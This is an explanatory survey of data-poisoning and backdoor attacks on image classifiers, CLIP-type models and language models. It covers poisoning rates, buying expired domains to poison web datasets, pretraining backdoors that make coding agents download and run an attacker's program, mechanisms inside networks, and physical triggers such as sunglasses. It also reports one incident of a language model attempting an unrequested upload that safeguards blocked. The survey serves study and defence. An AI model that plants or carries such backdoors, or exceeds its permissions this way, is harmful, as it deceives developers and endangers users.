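Clean-label poisoning is the hardest of the three to catch by eye, but the attacker must alter more of the target class or learn more about the victim's model. Comparing files with the originals would expose the changes, but the developer often has no originals, as when participants alter their own photographs before submitting them.

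A company that sends its own pictures out for labelling can check for clean-image poisoning by paying a second firm to label the same pictures and comparing the labels. The GCB paper recommends having several parties label the data in this way. Spot checks are less reliable when few labels are wrong. If 250 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures had false labels, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. A reviewer who did find one might take it for an honest mistake. In the researchers' test, an automated tool for finding label errors did not separate GCB's false labels from the correct ones, although they caution that other tools might.

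## How much poisoned data is needed and how it reaches a training set

The 250 false labels in the last example are 0.5% of CIFAR-100, but they would be 0.00006% of a collection of 400 million web pictures. Most studies report this share, called the poisoning rate, but the attacker's work depends on the number of examples to produce and place.

A larger dataset protects a model only if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker then has to poison more examples. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a larger dataset may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects more data usually draws on more sources that strangers control. The table shows how much the two measures differ. Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M are collections of captioned pictures from the web.

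| Dataset | Training pictures | 300 poisoned pictures as a share | Pictures needed to poison 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.6% | 500 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.02% | 13,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.00007% | 4.1 million |

### Models that learn from captioned pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions instead of pictures labeled from a fixed list of classes. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the two lists similar for a matching picture and caption and dissimilar for a mismatched pair. To classify a picture, a user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model outputs the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

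In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted backdoors in contrastive models trained on images and captions. They added a small patch to varied pictures and gave each one a caption that mentioned the target class, such as "basketball". The false captions act as false labels, so this is a form of mislabelled poisoning. But the attacker has less control than with an ordinary classifier, because training could also reduce the loss by changing how the model represents the captions. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions, which made it easier for the model to change how it represented the patch instead.

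The attack succeeded 50% of the time with 300 poisoned pictures among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions. The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture, and accuracy on clean pictures didn't fall measurably. The model gave pairs of unrelated pictures an average similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical, but 0.78 when both pictures had the patch.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites this result as evidence that CLIP needs a much lower poisoning rate than ordinary classifiers. But Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% with a typical 1% for clean-label attacks, which are harder than attacks that use false labels. Chen and colleagues' attack, which used glasses as the trigger and false labels, also needed to poison only about 0.01% of a large face-recognition dataset. The low rate may therefore depend more on the size of the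 dataset than on the type of model.

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pictures at 300 and varied the size of the dataset. The backdoor was about equally strong with 50,000 pictures and with 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pictures, it stayed strong up to a million pictures but weakened at two and three million. If 300 poisoned pictures also become too few at some dataset size, that size is larger than any they tested. The number needed thus seems to rise somewhat with the size of the dataset, but far more slowly than a fixed share would.

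Model size also mattered. Networks with a million weights never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. Larger models are usually more accurate, so a developer who chooses one for its accuracy may also make it easier to backdoor.

Targeted poisoning took far less data. Three poisoned examples among 3 million made the model misclassify one chosen picture 40% of the time.

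### Larger tests with text

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

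Every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents learned the backdoor, and the researchers saw no successful attack with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

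Souly and colleagues suggest that to learn a backdoor, a model needs a certain number of training updates that include poisoned data. In a separate test, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they put many in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), which is consistent with that explanation.

The figure of 250 applies to an easy task, however. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, tried a harder one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their models operated a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor was meant to make them type a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The backdoor also had to survive several later stages of training on clean data.

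The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts against the largest model, which had 4 billion weights. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would succeed. The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many tries, but it isn't comparable with the attack success rates for image classifiers, which allow one try per picture.

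When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate by the same generous measure was only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poisoned data for this trigger, training one model at each level. The success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest poisoning rate meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

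The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text the same, and their results suggest that the number depends heavily on what the model has to learn and how much clean training follows. Both studies give reason to doubt that larger models are safer. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the file-location trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion weights.

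### When one example is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs required either many poisoned examples or an attacker who knew all the training data. Their proof covers linear classifiers, linear regression (which predicts a number instead of a class) and a basic type of neural network whose layers set negative values to zero.

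The attacker doesn't need to see any training examples, but must know the size of the training set, the largest possible size of an input, the training method, the model's structure and the range of its outputs. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model. For neural networks, the proof assumes that the layers are very wide, that training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values, and that the attacker knows how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example.

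The proof treats each input as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every number in the input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arrow in a random direction is almost at right angles to all the clean ones. Clean examples therefore have little influence on how the model responds in that direction, and one long arrow can outweigh them all. For a linear classifier, the length r of the poisoned example must satisfy

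r > ½ [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)].

Here n is the number of training examples and R is the greatest length of a clean input. τ limits how closely the poisoned example lines up with any clean one, where 0 means the two are at right angles. C sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights.

The attacker needs only one poisoned example however large the dataset is, but that example must be longer when the dataset is larger. Suppose R and C are both 1 and τ is 0.1. With 1,000 training examples, r must be just over 100, so the poisoned example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one. With 10,000, it must be about 1,000 times as long.

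The exception is a direction in which clean data are always zero, like the corner pixel in the earlier example, which is black in every clean picture. Then τ is 0 and the formula reduces to r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so adding more of them doesn't weaken the backdoor. Clean data weaken a backdoor only to the extent that they resemble the trigger, which gives a mathematical reason why a fixed number of poisoned examples might work in a growing dataset.

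The proof does not show that one altered photograph could backdoor a modern image classifier. Pixel values stop at 255, so a picture's vector of pixel values cannot be a hundred times as long as that of a bright clean picture. However, Peinemann and colleagues report complete success in experiments on standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, with poisoned examples much smaller than the worst-case formula requires. They did not study whether a developer could detect the poisoned example, though checking for unusually large inputs would be an obvious way to look for it.

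### When clean data strengthen the backdoor

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Every example began with the same unusual instruction, which served as the trigger. When given the instruction, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before the training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%.

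They explain that when every example contains the trigger, the model has no reason to distinguish the trigger from the task itself. Clean examples of the same task supply the contrast. The effect also appeared in an MNIST classifier with mislabelled data. The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets. An attacker who poisons a large public dataset already has plenty of clean examples, so the finding matters more for how developers check data. A developer who tests a new batch by training a model on that batch alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding the batch to the rest of the data.

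### Buying a place in a web dataset

An attacker also has to get the poisoned examples into somebody's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this was cheap for many large image datasets.

The maintainers of these datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anybody can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

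At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection, for $60 a year by buying expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures, more than a hundred times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, about 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

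To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests without supplying any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that was enough by taking their own copy of LAION-400M and replacing pictures whose captions already suited the attack. With 1,000 replaced pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, this targeted poisoning could make a CLIP-type model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. They did not test a trigger that works on any picture, and Carlini and Terzis's results suggest that such a trigger would need more poisoned data.

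Some datasets are copies of a site, such as Wikipedia, that a maintainer makes on a schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a page is copied stays in that copy permanently. The researchers recommended that maintainers copy pages in an unpredictable order, or wait long enough for editors to correct them first.

### What dataset maintainers changed

For lists of web pictures, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The download tool can then reject any picture whose hash doesn't match. The researchers report that six of the ten datasets now follow this advice, and they added support for the checks to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had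 no hashes.

Hashes help only if download tools check them and if they are computed from the pictures themselves. Two older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools for those datasets did not check them. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, released hashes of the web addresses and captions, which would not reveal a replaced picture.

Strict checking also throws away good data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed between its release and August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and saw nothing that looked malicious. A developer who kept only exact matches would have lost at least 45% of the dataset, possibly without removing any poisoned pictures. Hashes also can't protect against pictures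 that were poisoned before the maintainer listed them, because they show only whether a picture has changed since then.

### Contractors, insiders and shared files

Attackers can also poison training data through the people who handle it, rather than through the public web. The labelling firm in the previous section could change labels without altering the pictures, and an employee with access to the data could change both. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get data for the later stages of training from outside contractors, and that an attacker could join one. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.

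These people can reach fewer examples than a web attacker could, but the datasets they work on are smaller, and they can often choose which examples to alter. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, one contractor who handles a few hundred pictures could be enough. Chen and colleagues used 57 poisoned faces, which one person could easily prepare in a day.

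Developers also use datasets and trained models that others share online. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make AI coding tools run malicious code. Gu and colleagues' examination of the Caffe Model Zoo showed that the same routes exist for image models. Even if a file's checksum matches, the publisher may have poisoned the file before posting it.

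### Has anyone done this outside research?

MITRE rates the maturity of each technique in ATLAS as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The highest rating, Realized, is only for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rated "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as Demonstrated. By MITRE's account, the technique works in demonstrations, but there is no established case of an attacker using it on a real system. MITRE rated some other techniques as Realized, such as collecting public AI models and data to prepare an attack.

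Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out the domain-buying attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different pictures. In a dataset of 3 million pictures, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in the part of LAION-400M that they checked. This is good evidence that nobody had used this method on a large scale in those two datasets by 2022. The search would not have found pictures that were malicious when the maintainers first listed them, or poisoning by a contractor or an employee.

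A suspicious output is also weak evidence of a backdoor. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address when asked to write a security rule. Cohere's safeguards blocked the connection, but the incident led to speculation about a backdoor. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the destinations varied between replays. A backdoor with one fixed target output would more likely have produced the same address each time, although the variation doesn't rule out a more flexible backdoor. The incident involved text, so even a confirmed backdoor would not have been an example of an image or sound trigger.

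## What happens in the model when the trigger appears

In a backdoored classifier, a triggered picture passes through the same layers as any other, and the trigger changes the numbers those layers compute.

### One stop sign, with and without a sticker

Each layer of a network consists of many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and typically outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Units in early layers respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers respond to combinations of these. The last layer turns the outputs of the layer before it into a score for each class.

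If someone puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign, early units register a yellow patch with straight edges, much as they would for any yellow object. In a backdoored network, some later units respond strongly to the combination of that colour and shape. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, measure the trigger's effect on a unit by subtracting its output for the clean picture from its output for the triggered one. They average the difference over many pictures, because the same trigger tends to affect similar units whatever the picture shows.

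These changes carry forward and add up in the layer just before the class scores. Let h be that layer's outputs for a clean picture, t the average change the trigger causes, and W and b the weights and constants of the last layer. The scores for the triggered picture are then roughly

W(h + t) + b = (Wh + b) + Wt.

The first part is the clean picture's scores. The second is roughly the same for every picture, so the trigger adds a nearly fixed amount to each class's score.

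In an invented example, one unit just before the last layer outputs 0 for a clean stop sign and 5 when the sticker is present. The last layer gives this unit a weight of 1.4 for "speed limit", −0.2 for "stop" and 0 for "warning", so the sticker raises the "speed limit" score by 7, lowers the "stop" score by 1 and leaves the "warning" score unchanged. The network converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all three.

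| Class | Score, clean | Score, triggered | Probability, clean | Probability, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 5 | 97.6% | 1.8% |
| Speed limit | 2 | 9 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Warning | 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The score for "stop" barely falls, so most of the evidence for the right answer is still there, but the sticker's contribution outweighs it. A working backdoor can still fail on some pictures. This sticker raises "speed limit" by 8 points relative to "stop", which isn't enough for a sign where "stop" leads by 9.

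### Units that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for such units in their backdoored models. The first layer of their digit classifier had 16 filters, each a template of five by five pixels. In the models whose backdoor shifted each digit's label by one, some of these filters appeared to detect only the trigger. The trigger was always the same bright pixels in the same dark corner, so one small template could match it.

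They found no such filters in the road-sign models. They suggest this was partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network may have built up its trigger detector over several layers. In the last layer that works with templates, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger didn't change the activity of the other neurons in that layer. These results compare average activity over clean and triggered pictures, so they don't show how the neurons behaved on each picture.

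A neuron that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the wrong answer, but an experiment by Gu and colleagues gives some evidence that these neurons did. To strengthen the backdoor, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by up to 100 before retraining the model on Swedish signs. The largest factor halved accuracy on triggered signs, to 30.8%, so the neurons clearly mattered. But it also cut accuracy on clean signs by 15.5 points, so some clean signs probably activated the neurons too, at least after amplification.

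*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) looked at how a whole layer represents triggered pictures. It followed six attacks through training and found that triggered examples formed their own clusters or enlarged existing ones. The equation for the scores would suggest this, since adding the same t to many different pictures moves them all in the same direction. Several defences look for such clusters or for unusually active units.

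### Whether the model learns the trigger first

Models usually learn poisoned examples before ordinary ones. Li and colleagues compared nine attacks and found that the most successful made the loss on poisoned examples fall fastest. They explain that an ordinary dataset always contains some hard pictures, which take many passes to learn, whereas an attacker adds a simple link between a pattern and a label. They also argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned data or works less well.

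*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes the head start to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that predict a label, such as a colour or texture, before more complicated ones. The researchers added a shortcut branch beside the network's deep main branch and measured how strongly the loss pushed on each. The two pushes were about equal at the start for all eight attacks they tested. Early in training, the push on the shortcut branch grew to more than 1,000 times the push on the deep branch for some attacks. The difference didn't last, and without intervention the deep branch eventually memorised the backdoor too.

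If a backdoor forms because the model learns the trigger faster than ordinary features, teaching it those features first should weaken the backdoor. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) reports a test of this on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned pictures, comparing a model that started from random weights with one pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs. The attack was much less successful against the pretrained model, especially during the first 100,000 training steps. The researchers conclude that a false association is harder to add once a model has firmly learned the natural features.

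Chen and colleagues' results with VGG-Face suggest that this doesn't hold for every trigger, since earlier training on clean faces made their random pattern easier to plant. But they retrained only the last layer, so their model couldn't develop new trigger detectors, and the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

The model doesn't always learn poisoned examples clearly faster than clean ones. Two of the nine attacks Li and colleagues tested slowed the fall in loss somewhat by manipulating the model's internal features. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions among BadNets attacks, which succeeded despite slow learning. This may be because an attack succeeds whenever the target class is the most probable, while the loss depends on how probable it is. A model that gives the target class 60% has a fairly high loss of 0.51, but the attack still succeeds.

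Both groups found that the loss on poisoned examples falls more slowly at lower poisoning rates. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, far more than many attacks need, so an attack that poisons less may be much harder to spot from how fast the model learns it. Their figures are also averages. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss early in training, and many clean examples have a low loss after about 20 passes through the data.

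### How closely the trigger must match

The trigger doesn't have to be equally strong in training and in use. Chen and colleagues blended their random pattern into training faces at one strength, then tested the model with the pattern at several strengths. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Poisoned pictures | Strength in training | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
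| 115 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

Success rises along every row, so a stronger pattern can activate a backdoor that the model learned from a fainter one. The model always gave the target's name when the researchers showed it the pattern without a face. A stronger pattern produces more activation in the units that detect it. It also obscures the face more, since blending at 0.5 halves the face's contribution to each pixel, and this probably accounts for part of the increase in success.

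The attack works less well when the pattern is fainter at test time than in training. With 1,154 poisoned pictures, a model trained with the pattern at a strength of 0.2 gave the target output for only 14.2% of faces with the pattern at 0.1, compared with 44.9% for a model trained at 0.1. The model appears to learn roughly how strong the pattern must be as well as what it looks like.

Seddik and Seddik calculate the effect of the trigger's strength in their one-neuron model, where the squared term (β/2)(u·x)² detects the trigger. Once training has fixed β, doubling the trigger's strength in use quadruples the term's push towards the target class. But β also grows with the square of the trigger's strength in training, if little of the data is poisoned and the trigger isn't extremely strong. Doubling the strength in both training and use therefore multiplies the push by 16. In a model without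 the squared term, the same change multiplies the push by only four.

This difference affects how strong a trigger the attacker needs. If the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its original size, the trigger must become ten times as strong in the simpler model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the one with a learned detector. The ability to learn features makes networks accurate, but it also makes them easier to backdoor. In experiments with simulated data and three image datasets, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor a network when it could adapt its internal features than when those features were frozen.

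Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows. It explains only part of that finding. Under Seddik and Seddik's formula, the trigger must be about 2.1 times as strong when there is 20 times as much clean data and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, but Souly and colleagues didn't change the trigger.

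Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that changing a trigger's position or appearance also weakens an attack if the trigger was the same in every training picture. When a patch appears in only one corner during training, nothing trains the network to respond to it the same way elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the wrong glasses likewise failed to activate the backdoor, even without the 85% confidence requirement.

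But a network can represent two triggers similarly even when their pixels differ. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor learned from one trigger also responds to triggers absent from the training data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the original trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time, and new triggers that the model represented similarly succeeded 97.1% of the time on average. New triggers without this similarity succeeded 10.1% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to chance.

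According to their analysis, a new trigger works when the network's internal representation of it matches that of the original, and similarity in pixels is neither necessary nor sufficient. This would explain why a pair of glasses that a person might confuse with the right one has no effect. The researchers designed the new triggers to resemble the original inside the network, so the 97.1% doesn't mean that backdoors respond to most unfamiliar triggers.

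### Spare capacity as an explanation

Spare capacity lets a model have a backdoor and still do its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum measure this spare capacity as memorisation capacity, which is how much a type of model can learn about inputs that ordinary data never contain.

The memorisation capacity of a type of model is the largest number of separate groups of inputs it can memorise, where ordinary data fall into any of the groups with probability zero. The model type can memorise k such groups if, for every way of giving each group one of two labels, some model of that type produces those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly.

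Suppose pictures have 1,000 pixels, of which 100 are black in every ordinary picture. A linear classifier can give those 100 pixels any weights without changing its answers on ordinary pictures, so its capacity is at least 100. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant as many backdoors at once as the capacity allows. If the capacity for the triggers available to the attacker is zero, no attack of this kind can meet all its goals. The capacity is zero, for example, when the model's boundary must be straight and pass through the centre of a region that ordinary data fill completely, because moving the boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs.

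The number of poisoned examples in the proof depends on the complexity of the model type and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis found something close to this in their experiments, as did Souly and colleagues. A need for spare capacity would also explain why Carlini and Terzis's smallest networks never learned the backdoor.

But capacity alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a backdoor. Turner and colleagues' network had the same capacity whether the poisoned pictures were labeled correctly or not, but it readily learned the patch only when the labels were wrong.

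How a developer trains the model also matters. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how quickly the loss on poisoned examples falls as a model gradually learns them. It finds a range of training settings that produce models with high clean accuracy and good resistance to backdoors. Similarly, Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier with a strict limit on the size of its weights can't fit enough poisoned examples if the trigger is small, even though it could without the limit. A developer can therefore partly control how much spare capacity a model uses, even in a large network.

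The proofs also assume two classes, a model that can classify all ordinary data perfectly, and training that reaches zero error where possible. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, which may be one reason poisoning sometimes lowers their clean accuracy by a few points, although the theory predicts no loss.

### Triggers as ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues observe that a network learns any feature that helps to predict the labels, and that a trigger is one such feature. They argue that triggers can't be distinguished from natural features in the data without assumptions about what ordinary data or attacks look like.

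Their main example is a backdoor triggered by hats. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. Every poisoned picture was a correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat, so a rule that rejected those pictures might also reject real photographs of cats in hats.

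Some triggers work without an attacker having interfered in training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and earlier research found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a model more likely to classify them as "deer". A definition of backdoors that requires an attacker excludes these triggers, but a developer who doesn't know the dataset's history may not be able to tell whether someone planted them.

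The argument still allows for detecting backdoors with the kind of further assumption Khaddaj and colleagues have in mind. For example, most people would be suspicious of a black-and-white square that appears on 500 unrelated pictures with the same wrong label, because of what they know about photographs. Every detection method makes some such assumption, and an attack that violates it can go undetected.

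Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. For instance, adding a picture of a rare dog breed should noticeably improve the model's answers for that breed, whereas adding one more picture with grass should barely change its answers for pictures with grass.

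To test the assumption, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and, for each, trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then scored each example with their estimate of the trigger's strength and checked whether poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. In seven of the eight settings, a randomly chosen poisoned example outscored a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, it did so 60.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

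The exception was an attack with mislabelled pictures that poisoned 5% of the data. Half the dataset contained enough poisoned pictures for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack was very effective. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99.3%. Another mislabelled attack at the same 5% rate had passed the original test, so the point at which a trigger stops gaining strength depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned examples.

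Manoj and Blum's theory fits triggers that never appear in ordinary pictures, such as a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. It doesn't cover triggers that do, such as hats or green backgrounds. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument covers both kinds, but their measure of strength describes how quickly a model learns a feature without explaining why some features are so much easier to learn than others.

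## Objects and sounds as triggers, from road signs to robots

An attacker whose trigger is a hat or a tennis ball can wear the hat or leave the ball on a table for the camera to record, instead of pasting the object into a picture. This matters for door-entry systems, cars and robots, where pictures go straight from a camera to the model and nobody has a chance to edit them.

### What a camera does to a trigger

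A digital trigger reaches the model with the pixel values the attacker chose, but a real object produces different values in every photograph. To a camera with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a standard 7.6-centimetre Post-it note on a road sign appears about 15 pixels wide from five metres away and about four from 20 metres. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera halves that width. Sun and shade change the note's brightness, the sensor adds random noise, and compression discards some of the fine detail.

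A model that has memorised one arrangement of pixels may not recognise a trigger after it has been printed and photographed, as happened when Wang and colleagues did this to pictures with a corner patch. Dao, Doan and Wong argue in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that a physical trigger works only if the model has learned to recognise the object in general, because the object's shape, size, position and colour vary between photographs.

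In return, the attacker does not have to hide the trigger. People see sunglasses, phones and potted plants all day, so one used as a trigger can be in full view without arousing suspicion.

### A note on a sign and glasses on a face

In an early test of a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. They had added the note to the training pictures digitally and couldn't tilt it to match each sign's angle, but the model still responded to the real note, classifying the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is not a success rate. They report only one photograph of one sign, so the result shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often it does.

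Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in the same year. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 unedited pictures. To test the attack with one friend, they poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses. They also added as many as 180 other faces with the glasses blended in digitally, because they found the attack needed both real and edited pictures. The training data did not include that friend's face.

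With 40 poisoned pictures, the sunglasses worked in all five photographs of two of the people. For each of the other three, at least one photograph still failed with 200 poisoned pictures. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned pictures they worked in at least one photograph of each person. One working angle may be enough to fool a camera that keeps scanning while the person moves. Some successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

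Starting from a network already trained on millions of clean faces did not clearly protect against the attack. For one person in reading glasses, 20 poisoned pictures were enough for complete success against that network, while 200 weren't enough against the network trained from scratch. These differences are rough because there were only five test photographs per person, but the results show that a trigger can still work when a new person wears it.

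### Accessories, cats and household objects

Dao and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Wenger and colleagues collected 3,205 photographs to test facial accessories as triggers. Like the two tests from 2017, the study relied on mislabelled examples, which a reviewer could notice.

Dao and colleagues tested whether a physical trigger could work without false labels and without the object appearing in any poisoned picture. Their attack works much like Sleeper Agent. It makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures to imitate the effect of mislabelled photographs of the object. Ten volunteers posed with seven accessories for 9,790 photographs, and the researchers took another 1,406 of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. They trained one model to recognise 100 people and another to recognise 46 kinds of animal.

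The table shows how often the real object produced the target output when the developer retrained the whole network. The attacker had poisoned between 26 and 30 pictures, about 0.25% of the training set.

| Object | Mislabelled pictures with the object pasted in | Mislabelled photographs of the real object | Correctly labelled pictures without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
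| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Pasted-in objects were a poor substitute for real ones, which fits Chen and colleagues' experience. Sunglasses and beards, which always sit in the same place on a face, also worked better than balls and phones, which can be any size and anywhere in the picture. The clean-label attack did about as well as mislabelled photographs. Its lead on the cat pictures, which Dao and colleagues emphasise, is smaller than the variation between training runs when the trigger is a tennis ball. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

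The success rates may overstate how well the attack works on new photographs. The attacker used half of the photographs showing the object to design the poisoned pictures, and the researchers tested on all of them. If the attack worked on every photograph in the attacker's half, an overall rate of 75.3% would mean only 50.6% on the others. For the sunglasses, the same calculation still gives more than 98%.

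Each figure for faces also comes from one volunteer, whom the model mistook for one other person. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), tested sunglasses on five pairs of people. When the attacker altered a tenth of the target person's pictures, changing pixels by up to 16 on the 255-point scale, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for every pair. With a limit of 8, success ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the pair.

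The pair with the 98% rate was unusually easy. Even when the training data contained no pictures of the trigger, the model mistook the first person in sunglasses for the second about 26% of the time. The researchers suspect that the second person's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses.

In the 2024 version, Dao and colleagues call accidental activation a key limitation, because objects and people the attacker hadn't intended could produce the target output. If a pair of sunglasses triggered the backdoor for any wearer, an innocent person might set it off and report the error. The researchers therefore designed the attack for one source class, such as an employee who wants the system to mistake them for the chief executive.

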